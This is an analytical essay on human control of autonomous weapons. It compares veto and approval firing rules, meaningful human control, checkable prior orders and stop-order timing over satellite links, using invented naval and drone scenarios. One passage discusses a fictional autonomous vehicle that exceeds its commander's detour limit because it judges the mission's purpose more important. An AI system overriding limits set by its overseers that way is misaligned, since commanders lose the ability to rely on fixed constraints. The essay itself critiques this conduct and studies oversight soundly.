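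The evidence helps only if it can reveal a mistake rather than repeat it. A report of "missile boat, 94 per cent" comes from the same software that may have misidentified the vessel, so the watch officer needs to see the picture. General Atomics proposes that aircraft report sparingly, which makes mistakes harder to catch because an aircraft that doesn't detect a problem may not report it. The supervisor must also understand what the evidence means. Search warns that the new aircraft can act in ways that are unexpected but correct, and that no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a surprising aircraft is "smart or broken". Supervisors need to tell the difference because they would lose much of the benefit of autonomy if they stopped every surprising action, and would eventually let a fault through if they allowed them all.

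A supervisor can stop the boat only if the order reaches it before launch and the software obeys. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that most of their future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. The supervisor also needs spare attention. Search describes a hypothetical fighter pilot so busy intercepting an enemy that he or she can send an order only once every five minutes, which is enough time for the drone boat to complete ten of its 30-second countdowns.

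The last step in the argument treats not stopping an attack as deciding on it. This holds only if the supervisor knew about the attack, understood it and had time to act. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that increasing autonomy changes the pace of human decisions and can erode the decision loop. That would make these conditions harder to meet.

### When the supervisor saw nothing

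The main conceptual objection is that a supervisor who saw nothing has not consented to an attack by failing to stop it. A watch officer who studies the picture, agrees that it shows a missile boat and lets the countdown run has made a decision. But the uncrewed boat also fires if the picture never arrived or the officer was looking at another screen, because in each case it receives no stop order.

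Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the boat mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat 100 times. A usable picture arrives in time in 90 cases, the officer recognises the fishing boat in 90 per cent of those, and the stop order arrives before launch in 90 per cent of the cases where the officer sends one:

100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73

The officer prevents 73 attacks, and the boat fires on the other 27 fishing boats. In ten of those cases the officer has no usable picture, in nine the officer misjudges it, and in eight the order comes too late. In the nine misjudged cases, the officer arguably chooses to let the attack continue, but believes the target is a missile boat. In the other 18, nobody decides to let the boat fire on that vessel.

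Defenders of this view can answer that requiring approval doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's law-of-war institute, says that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds isn't exercising judgment, and is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". An officer who has examined the picture exercises judgment whether the next step is to approve the attack or to let it proceed. Still, if the officer doesn't respond, the fishing boat is sunk only when the system can attack without approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision on the loop turns into rubber-stamping in realistic conditions, which would mean that operators often fail to object when they should.

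The more important reply is that commanders are responsible for how they arrange supervision. The Lieber Institute holds that "nothing can relieve commanders of responsibility for how a battle is conducted", and the Cipher Brief also assigns all responsibility for the mission to the commander. A captain who posts one exhausted lookout can't excuse a collision by saying the lookout saw nothing. Similarly, someone at the drone boat's headquarters decided how many boats each watch officer would follow, how long the countdown would last and whether the boat could fire without sending a picture. These decisions involved trade-offs. A five-minute countdown would give the officer much more time to look, but an enemy missile boat at 40 knots covers about six kilometres in that time and may fire first.

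This reply identifies someone to hold responsible, but a person can be responsible for something they did not control. The captain answers for the collision precisely because nobody on the bridge had proper control of the ship at the time. A commander who gives one officer ten boats and 30 seconds per target has made a decision about staffing and risk, and may deserve blame for it even if nobody decided whether to attack the fishing boat.

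## The view that a power to stop an attack is not a decision to make it

Critics of control by veto think that somebody should have decided whether to attack that fishing boat, and that blaming someone afterwards is no substitute. In their view, a person controls an attack by judging that this target should be hit now, and a supervisor who can only interrupt the attack may never make that judgment.

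### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire without human approval, and considered this legal if the software properly assessed the requirements of the law of war. The drone boat in the strait works this way, except that its watch officer has 30 seconds to object.

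In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, objected to this passage and asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini cite an earlier use of the phrase from 2001–2002, but credit the group with putting it at the centre of the debate.

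Article 36 pointed out that a human would always set some limits on an autonomous weapon's mission, but held that this was clearly not enough. It listed three requirements. The people responsible for an attack must have information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object has come up as a target. A human operator must start the attack by a "positive action". The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

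Letting a countdown run is not a positive action. The commander arguably acted by sending the drone boat out, but Article 36 wanted control over each attack. It accepted that one attack may include several targets, but not that a weapon could carry out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Four missiles fired at different vessels over 48 hours look like separate attacks.

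In a paper for a UN meeting, Article 36 (2016) argued that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. Such a person adds nothing to the computer's conclusion and has no basis for refusing it. The group chose the word "meaningful" to mark a threshold that governments still had to define.

As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, many users dropped the last three words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people then read it as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. This helps explain how supporters and critics of the veto can both claim the phrase. A commander who can recall the drone boat has some control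 over the weapon, even if no one has considered the vessel it is about to sink. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* insists on control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

### What the law of war asks a person to judge

The critics base their legal argument on the premise that the law of war binds people, not machines. Before an attack, people must do what is feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Whether it is one depends on the advantage of destroying it in the circumstances at the time. They must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not attack an objective unless a human has made a legal judgment about that objective at that time.

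Suppose the drone boat's software correctly identifies an enemy missile boat, but a crowded ferry is passing close behind it. A watch officer whose job is to catch misidentified vessels will find nothing wrong with the label "missile boat, 94 per cent". An officer who must decide whether to attack the vessel now has more reason to notice the ferry. An officer with a veto could consider the same question, but the attack will go ahead even if the officer never does.

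The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war and promotes the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates the weapon. On this view, the commander of the drone boat did decide to attack, but without knowing which vessels the boat would strike. The commander must judge in advance whether every strike the boat might make, anywhere in the patrol box during the 48 hours, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins. It also holds that advance instructions are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch.

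Article 36 worries that such reasoning could stretch "an attack" to mean ever larger operations. If one judgment can cover a two-day patrol of a strait, a navy may later claim that one judgment covers a month in a whole sea. The commander would still make a decision, but would know less and less about what the boat would hit.

### Two defaults for the same boat

The navy could keep the same boat, link and officer and change only the firing rule, so that the boat attacks only if the officer approves within 30 seconds.

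The table uses the earlier invented figures of a 90 per cent chance each for a usable picture, a correct judgment and an order that arrives in time. An officer without a usable picture sends no order.

| Rule | Attacks on 100 fishing boats mistaken for missile boats | Attacks on 100 real missile boats |
|---|---|---|
| Attack unless stopped | 27 | 92 |
| Do not attack unless approved | 8 | 73 |

The new rule spares 19 fishing boats but also 19 missile boats, which may go on to sink other vessels. In a strait with many fishing boats and few enemies, this trade-off strongly favours approval. A navy expecting a mass attack might weigh it differently.

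The rules also differ in who made the mistakes. Under the approval rule, an officer looked at each of the eight fishing boats and wrongly chose to attack it, whereas under the veto rule nobody made that choice in 18 of the 27 cases. If the link fails entirely, the veto rule lets the uncrewed boat keep attacking unless the navy has instructed it otherwise, while the approval rule makes it hold fire.

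### The Red Cross and the campaigners

The organisations that want new law on autonomous weapons do not all say the same thing about a veto. The ICRC (2021) recommends two bans, one on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and one on those that target people. It would allow others within a combination of legal limits:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
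- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates;
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on the human role, with effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

The drone boat fits the first limit well, since a missile boat is a military object by nature. Its veto partly meets the last limit, if 30 seconds is long enough. But the ICRC's example of a suitable place at sea is far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, so the patrol would not meet the third limit even if the veto never failed. An earlier working paper, ICRC (2019), called human supervision on the loop and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". ICRC (2026) keeps the combination of limits and adds that a weapon must destroy or neutralise itself where necessary.

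In January 2026, Human Rights Watch commented on a UN draft text and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" would serve equally well as a name for the standard. It also wanted a ban on systems that target people, and the return of a deleted passage requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. The statement did not discuss vetoes. However, in a 2012 report the organisation had classed weapons with too little supervision as out of the loop, so a veto that seldom works would be unlikely to satisfy it.

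Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Article 36 helped to found, puts more weight on whether users understand the weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the same UN talks in March that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a system is a key part of that control. In a second statement that day, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), the coalition said it believed many of the more complex systems could not be under such control at all. If so, adding a stop button would not help. The coalition also named automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as a threat to control.

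The ICRC treats supervision as one condition for using weapons it would otherwise permit, while Human Rights Watch treats a lack of control as a reason to ban the weapon. All three organisations want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. None of these statements requires human approval of every shot. Article 36's "positive action" comes closest, but it applies to each attack rather than each shot.

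### Responding to reasons, and a person who understands

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define such control without requiring that someone have a button to press. They adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and proposed two necessary conditions for it.

They call the first "tracking". The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Drone-boat software that has learned to recognise missile boats by their speed could similarly mistake a fishing boat racing home ahead of a storm for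 a missile boat.

A satellite veto can improve tracking, because the "system" includes the people and their displays as well as the software. If the officer sees the nets and stops the attack, or learns of a ceasefire and forbids weapons, the uncrewed boat's behaviour changes for the right reason. In the invented example, the veto prevents attacks on 73 of the 100 fishing boats. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not be perfect, but they do not specify how good it must be. Few people would accept 27 wrongful attacks. Without the satellite link, the uncrewed boat can respond only to what its software recognises.

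The second condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. A veto does little to meet this condition. The watch officer may know that the watch will be blamed for a sunken fishing boat without knowing that the software relies on speed. The engineers may know about the speed problem but assume that the officer will catch the mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers and commanders, and conclude that such a system is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well. Better training could close the gap, with or without a veto.

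Their theory supports the critics only in part. They doubted that the robots of 2018 could meet the first condition if left to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. But they rejected the claim that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and thought that highly autonomous weapons might one day qualify for suitable operations. They also pointed out that control does not make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime may have full control of it.

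### When approval is empty or too slow

Defenders of the veto are right that approving an attack can be a formality. An officer who approves all of the uncrewed boat's reports by reflex would let it attack 90 of the 100 fishing boats, more than three times as many as an attentive officer with a veto would. The other ten would escape only because the approvals arrived too late.

Article 36 had already accepted that approval is necessary for control but not sufficient. It ruled out pressing "fire" without awareness, and said the person approving also needs information and time to think. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania goes further, saying that meaningful human control was never an argument that humans must "pull the trigger" for every shot. The Center is right about single shots, but Article 36 did ask for a human action to start each attack. The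 objection does show that changing the default is not enough, because the officer also needs few enough reports to consider each one.

Speed is a harder problem. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, too little time for a ship's crew to discuss a response. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that humans should normally choose the targets, with exceptions that governments have agreed. They would accept supervision with a veto for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. They would demand more control over weapons that loiter or swarm, because these are harder to predict.

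Under their normal rule, a human would have to select the target, at least from a list of options, so even approving the boat's choice would not be enough. They would accept approval alone for targets that people had identified at the planning stage, or in structured settings where a human had confirmed that no civilians were present, but a strait with fishing boats is not such a setting.

Other weapons can be slowed down. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. The ICRC says the law may require a slower weapon if the faster one acts too quickly for anyone to intervene and the slower one is feasible and would spare civilians. The drone boat has a weak claim to an exception because nobody is on board. If it waits for approval and an enemy missile boat fires first, the navy may lose only the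 drone boat, unless the enemy is targeting a crewed ship nearby.

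## The view that control lies mainly in the orders given before launch

Both the veto and the approval rule place the human decision in the last 30 seconds before the drone boat fires. Other officers, lawyers and engineers think people control an attack mainly through decisions made hours or months earlier, when they choose the weapon, the type of target, the area, the length of the mission and the conditions for aborting it.

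If this view is right, a live override is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Nobody can recall an ordinary missile, yet the person who fires it at a chosen ship controls the attack. A watch officer with a perfect link can't make up for a patrol box that crosses a ferry route, or for software that nobody tested on fishing boats.

Supporters hold this view for two reasons. One is that armed forces already exercise control mostly through planning and orders, which would be true even if satellite links never failed. The other is that links will fail, so vehicles need orders they can follow without a link.

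### A bombing raid in the rain

Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC guest post that does not give the organisation's own position, describes an F-16 pilot's mission to bomb a military compound on a wet, overcast night. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim point and a weather forecast. Other people have already chosen the compound, checked that it is a lawful target and worked out how to limit the damage. The pilot flies to within range, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The bombs then steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot makes no legal assessment of the compound and probably never sees it.

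If control depended on what the person who fires the weapon knows and decides, this routine raid by a crewed aircraft would barely count as under human control. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Drawing on conversations with more than 50 practitioners, Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across many people at different stages, and that it is better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

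The comparison overstates the control that the drone boat's commander has, though. The F-16's planners approved an attack on one fixed compound, whereas the boat's commander approves a class of vessel and relies on software to identify which vessels belong to it. All of the drone boat's targets turn up unexpectedly, and Ekelhof accepts that a pilot's part in checking that an attack is lawful may be very different in such cases.

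Australia made a broader version of the argument in a 2019 paper for UN talks, which described what it called a "system of control". Sanders (2024), a former legal officer in the Australian Army, describes the system's nine stages in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They start with a government's strategic priorities and include testing, legal review, rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use weapons) and an evaluation after the event. Even a rifle goes through a similar process. A government decides to buy it, testers confirm that it works, somebody trains the soldier, and a commander limits when the soldier may fire.

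Sanders explains that suitable design and limits on use could allow an autonomous weapon to carry out lawful strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. The people who program or deploy the weapon would have to block in advance any strike that requires a judgement software can't make, such as whether a military gain justifies the likely harm to civilians.

The Australian Mission in Geneva has asked for talks that reflect how modern armed forces exercise control. It has also called it logically impossible for uncontrolled or unpredictable systems to be militarily useful, which goes too far. A weapon that sinks nine missile boats and one fishing boat could be very useful to a navy, even if nobody could have predicted which of the ten strikes would hit the fishing boat.

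Sanders sees two dangers in the Australian approach. Since the nine stages largely describe what armed forces already do, a force could adopt them without any new effort. And with so many people involved, each may assume that someone else is responsible for compliance with the law. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* imagines a strike that kills six noncombatants, and asks about the designers and the campaign planner as well as the operator. It is sensible to ask about all of them, but each may have made a defensible decision on the assumption that another would catch the mistake. In a Dutch version of the idea, the "wider loop", commanders exercise control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject this version as too permissive.

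### Commanding a machine by intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed an "advance control directive", in which commanders and experts would agree beforehand, without time pressure, on what an autonomous system may do. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want in case they later can't decide for themselves. The aim was to make decisions before launch as careful as decisions about life and death ought to be.

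Commanders would first have to learn how the system behaves. Devitt proposes slowing down fast systems in simulation so that people can work through each decision, and speeding up slow ones so that people don't lose interest. The drone boat's commander might watch a simulated 48-hour patrol in an hour, stopping at every vessel the software classified. Unlike a patient's medical directive, which concerns the patient's own body, the commander's directive puts fishermen at risk without their consent.

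Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adopted Devitt's phrase and tied it to mission command, as when an officer directs a patrol without approving every shot. They think "control" suits machines that need close supervision, and "command" fits better as machines do more on their own. The commander decides the mission's purpose and how much risk to accept, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission.

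They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it.

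Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. The detour was probably the right choice for the soldier. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because it judged that the commander's purpose mattered more, and a drone boat that treated the edge of its patrol box the same way would be dangerous. For prior orders to count as control over weapons, the vehicle must treat some of them as fixed, whatever it infers about the commander's purpose.

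### Orders for a vehicle out of contact

The military argument starts from the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the links between small drones and their operators. Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that most drones need a person to steer, navigate, operate the camera and guide the final approach to a target, so they are useless without the link. The few autonomous ones follow a rigid plan and can't change their tasks without a human.

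Corbett proposes giving drones a version of "commander's intent", the short statement of purpose that lets soldiers carry on when their orders no longer fit or they lose contact with headquarters. The part that adapts best to machines is the list of key tasks, which a unit must complete for the operation to succeed. Operators would load these tasks before launch, and the drone would switch to them if it lost contact.

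In Corbett's example, a unit ranks certain enemy systems by importance and sends out drones to find them. The drones lose contact soon after take-off. Each one visits the places on a stored list in order and compares its camera images with the ranked list of systems. When it finds a match, it works out the coordinates, flies back towards its operator until the link returns, reports the target and receives new instructions.

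The drone in this example finds targets but never attacks them. Human operators get the coordinates and can still decide whether to fire. Corbett says the necessary techniques exist separately, but no single military drone combines them. Corbett also treats the use of force without explicit human approval as an open question.

The argument about jamming shows that a vehicle needs good prior orders, but not that those orders give people enough control over an attack. Someone who accepts everything Corbett says about jamming could conclude that armed vehicles should stay out of places where their supervisors can't reach them. To justify letting a vehicle attack without a link, supporters also need the argument about command. Hepworth and colleagues connect the two arguments by pointing out that a weapon that relies on constant supervision gives an enemy more to attack, and that delegating decisions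 makes the weapon more resilient.

### An order that software can check

If control lies mainly in the orders, someone should check them before launch. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes the most detailed method for doing this, called the Mission Execution Ontology. The US Naval Postgraduate School and the weapons maker Raytheon carried out the study, and Raytheon paid for it. The ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts, including missions, goals, constraints, end conditions and vehicle features, and the relations between them.

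The school learned from its own underwater vehicles why such orders should be simple. In the 1990s its researchers equipped a vehicle called Phoenix with software that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning. It worked at sea, but they realised they could not, in general, prove that such software would carry out a given mission correctly. For the next vehicle, Aries, they used a fixed number of states so that they could check every possible outcome. They later settled on three outcomes for each phase of a mission: success, failure and exception. An exception covers cases such as a vehicle breaking a constraint or being about to break one.

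An order for the drone boat, this time with no countdown and no veto, might read:

- **Area:** stay inside the patrol box, except on the way there and back, and fire only at targets inside it.
- **Time:** search and attack for 48 hours from arrival, and no longer.
- **Target:** enemy missile boats only.
- **Prohibition:** do not fire if any other vessel is within two kilometres of the target.
- **Abort rule:** if fuel runs low, a camera fails or the boat is unsure of its position, lock the missiles and return.

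In the method's first step, planners divide the mission into phases and say what follows each outcome.

| Phase | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sail to the box | Go to 2 | Go to 4 | Abort rule applies: go to 4 |
| 2. Search | Target found: go to 3 | Time runs out: go to 4 | Abort rule applies: go to 4 |
| 3. Attack | Go to 2 | Go to 2 | Prohibition applies: hold fire, go to 2. Abort rule applies: go to 4 |
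| 4. Return | End | Drift with missiles locked and call for help | Drift with missiles locked and call for help |

Brutzman and colleagues write the orders in a language that both people and machines can read, and convert them into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "search – has constraint – patrol box". They add that if an officer can't fully understand and approve an order, it is probably unclear and needs more work.

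The second step is to have software test the statements for gaps and contradictions. Four phases with three outcomes each give 12 cases, so the software can check them all. It would detect if a planner had forgotten to say what happens when the return fails, or had told the boat to leave the box to look for survivors while the area rule forbade it. Because the ontology also describes the vehicle, the software could flag a boat whose radar can't pick up small vessels two kilometres from a target.

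The third step is to run the mission in a simulator, which can expose flaws that are not contradictions. Under the order above, for example, a boat that had fired its four missiles would keep finding targets, trying and failing to attack them, and searching again until the 48 hours were up. The planners would add "no missiles left" to the abort rule and repeat the steps until they were satisfied.

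The check can show that an order is complete and consistent, but an order to sink every fishing boat in the strait could also pass unless somebody had written a rule against it. The check also doesn't show whether the boat can tell a missile boat from a fishing boat. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which is about civilian software agents, distinguishes failures in specifying rules, translating them for the machine, getting it to comply and inspecting the results. The naval method helps mainly with specifying and translating.

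Brutzman and colleagues tested this approach in simulation on four naval missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, driving off pirates and dealing with a deceptive signal from a hospital ship. They wrote that all four missions still needed demonstrations. In the two missions that could involve lethal force, they required a human to authorise the force before it was used. Although they had done the most to make prior orders checkable, they still thought a later human decision was necessary in these two missions.

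### Turkey's reading of the UN text

A government that wants to rely on orders of this kind needs international rules that allow them. At the final 2026 session of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, a few hours before the group was due to adopt its report, Turkey's delegate stated for the record how the country read the draft. According to the UN's unofficial transcript, the delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey also understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, as long as a human had approved the mission's limits beforehand.

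The delegate did not say that prior orders are enough. The statement fits on-the-loop supervision equally well, because a navy whose officers can veto each attack doesn't have constant direct control either. The two functions the delegate named are also easier to defend than a two-day search for ships to sink. In the same statement, Turkey said that the references created no new legal standard and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

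### When a hospital ship sails in

No commander can write a rule for everything that might happen in a strait over two days. Suppose a hospital ship, which the law of war protects from attack, enters the patrol box 30 hours after the drone boat arrives. The boat's software recognises the ship and does not attack it. The ship then sends out fast launches to pick up survivors from a sinking, and the software, which has never encountered such launches, mistakes one for a missile boat. No other vessel is within two kilometres of the launch, and the boat fires on it, in accordance with an order that was sensible when the commander gave it.

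An enemy can also change the scene on purpose. In the hospital-ship mission that Brutzman and colleagues devised, an adversary makes the ship appear to emit a warship's signals. In one version, the uncrewed vehicles react immediately and attack the ship, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other, the vehicles compare the signals with what else they know about the ship and need a human's permission to use lethal force. They don't get it, so they report the threat and look for the real enemy.

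Supporters of prior orders reply that a commander who can't foresee 48 hours should not give a 48-hour order. The planners' task shrinks quickly as the mission gets shorter. A hospital ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres an hour, so to rule out its arrival they need to know about every such ship within a distance of roughly

distance (km) ≈ 28 × mission length (hours)

That is more than 1,300 kilometres in every direction for the full patrol but under 170 kilometres for a six-hour patrol, which makes the area they have to know about 64 times smaller. A smaller box also helps because fewer ships will cross it.

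The ICRC accepted in 2019 that limits on task, time and area might reduce a weapon's unpredictability "to some extent", but warned that machine learning introduces its own unpredictability. If a vehicle's software can't recognise a hospital boat, a shorter patrol makes the vehicle less likely to meet one but doesn't help the software identify it.

Tight limits also make each boat less useful. Suppose the navy confines the boat to a sixth of the box for six hours instead of 48. If enemy missile boats are equally likely to turn up anywhere in the box at any moment, the boat will meet about one forty-eighth as many of them. To cover the whole box for two days, the navy would need six boats and 48 separate orders, each with somebody checking the latest picture of the strait. This would greatly improve control, because an attack would come on average three hours after a human had considered the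 area instead of 24, but it would also take up much of the staff time that autonomy was supposed to save. Hepworth and colleagues say that a robot limited to a few actions in very constrained settings "will offer little utility for a commander".

An option that sacrifices less is to keep the large box but order the vehicle to hold fire and ask for help if a kind of vessel appears that the order doesn't mention. Baum and colleagues recommend this combination for software agents, with advance rules for when a human must step in. They intend the rules to complement live intervention rather than replace it.

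The rule works for the drone boat only if the software detects that something is new, and it registered no uncertainty about the launch. The rule also depends on a link to headquarters. Without one, the boat must go on holding fire, so an enemy who cuts the link disarms it for as long as the unfamiliar vessel stays. Someone who values prior orders because they express a commander's judgement can accept that loss, but it removes much of the reason for having them if they were meant to let the boat keep fighting without contact.

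## Whether a stop order can reach the vehicle in time

If a ceasefire begins or a bus stops beside the target after launch, only a stop order that takes effect before the commitment point can prevent the attack. Supporters of control by veto assume that stop orders will usually take effect in time.

### The time budget

A stop order prevents an attack only if

reporting delay + time to notice + time to decide + time to obtain authority + sending delay + vehicle's reaction time < time left before the commitment point

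The clock starts when the event that ought to stop the attack takes place.

- The reporting delay lasts until evidence of the event appears on the supervisor's screen. It includes any wait for the vehicle's next report.
- The time to notice lasts until the supervisor sees that something is wrong.
- The time to decide lasts until the supervisor concludes that the attack should stop.
- The time to obtain authority lasts until somebody entitled to give the order agrees to it. It is zero if the supervisor is that person.
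- The sending delay lasts until the vehicle has the complete order. It includes any wait for a working link and any repeats.
- The reaction time lasts until the vehicle has checked the order and begun to turn away or locked its missiles.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, use a similar idea to score human control over cyber weapons. One of their five scores depends on the time between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible. Another depends on whether people can always abort the action or need a channel that may be unavailable. The total is a weighted sum in which time counts for only a tenth. A weapon whose actions were irreversible as soon as anyone could see them, but which scored perfectly on everything else, would therefore get 0.90 out of 1. That is above the pass mark of 0.875 that they calculate for a target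 with an 85 per cent chance of being civilian. They also require a separate check on each score, which matters because an order that arrives too late can't prevent the harm, however well people understand the weapon.

### An attack drone over two satellite links

Suppose an attack drone is flying at 50 metres a second towards a rocket launcher parked on a road. The drone is 2,500 metres away when a bus stops beside the launcher. The commitment point, after which the drone can no longer turn away in time, is 250 metres from the target. The operator, who is watching live video, therefore has 2,250 ÷ 50 = 45 seconds to notice the bus and get a stop order to the drone.

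The shortest possible signal delays follow from the satellite's height and the speed of light, about 299,800 kilometres a second. Each message has to go up to the satellite and down again. If the satellite is directly overhead, the one-way delays are:

- low orbit, 550 kilometres up: 2 × 550 ÷ 299,800 ≈ 0.004 seconds
- geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up: 2 × 35,786 ÷ 299,800 ≈ 0.239 seconds

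Real links are slower because the satellite is rarely overhead, the equipment needs time to process each message, and the message usually continues over a network on the ground. *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM* (Barua, 2026) puts the round trip at 0.025 to 0.14 seconds through low orbit and 0.54 to 0.75 seconds through geostationary orbit. Measured times are similar. Techlicious reports round trips above 0.67 seconds in early 2026 for HughesNet and Viasat, which use geostationary satellites. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) reports a median of about 0.04 seconds each way over Starlink in central Copenhagen.

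The table uses these measured delays. The human times and the drone's reaction time are invented.

| | Low orbit (seconds) | Geostationary (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting delay | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Time to notice the bus | 10 | 10 |
| Time to decide | 12 | 12 |
| Time to obtain authority | 15 | 15 |
| Sending delay | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Drone's reaction time | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 39.08 | 39.68 |
| Left over from 45 seconds | 5.92 | 5.32 |

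The operator saves the bus on either link, with five or six seconds to spare. People take 37 seconds to notice the bus, decide and ask permission, and the drone covers 1,850 metres in that time. The signals take less than a second, in which the drone covers 4 metres with the low-orbit link or 34 metres with the geostationary one.

If the bus stops when the drone is less than about 2,200 metres from the launcher, the stop order arrives too late over either link. Letting the operator stop the attack without asking anyone would cut this distance by 750 metres, while changing from a geostationary to a low-orbit satellite would cut it by 30 metres. The designers could also give the operator more time by making the drone circle once before its final approach.

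The type of satellite matters much more for steering. Barua assumes that a trained pilot needs only a quarter of a second to see something and react. In one of Barua's examples, an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second has 20 metres, or 0.4 seconds, in which to respond, which leaves 0.15 seconds for the signals. A low-orbit link can just about manage that, but a geostationary link can't. However, a quarter of a second is only long enough for a reflex, and nobody can work out in that time whether a vehicle beside a rocket launcher is a civilian bus. The signals would take longer than the operator only if the operator already had a finger on the button and needed no further thought.

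Low-orbit links are also now so fast that further improvement would hardly affect a stop order. CircleID's *Starlink Update* reports that Starlink's round trip fell from 44 milliseconds in 2022 to about 24 in late 2025. The attack drone flies one metre in the 20 milliseconds saved. Starlink reported a median of 25.7 milliseconds for American customers at peak hours in June 2025, while Techlicious cites speed tests showing around 50. Both figures are for ordinary internet users. A commander on another continent might also need 10,000 kilometres of optical cable, adding about 50 milliseconds each way.

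Supervisors of the drone boat in the strait have 30 seconds to stop it from firing. Assuming the human steps take as long as before and the boat takes one second to lock its missiles, a watch officer who can forbid weapons without asking the commander needs about 23 seconds. If the officer had to ask first, the total would be 38 seconds, and the boat would already have fired.

### Dropouts, trees and storms

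A median delay is a poor guide to the longest delays. *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes a 15-second cycle in Starlink's delay, with spikes when a terminal changes satellites. The connection also drops out at times. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) found that 87 per cent of Starlink dropouts lasted less than two seconds and 2.7 per cent lasted more than five, with the longest lasting 31 seconds.

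If the station kept resending the order, most of these dropouts would fit within the drone operator's six-second margin, but the 31-second one would not. Dropouts were most frequent at about eight in the evening, when household internet use peaks. An armed force that uses a commercial network may therefore have a less reliable link when civilian use is heavy, regardless of what is happening in the war.

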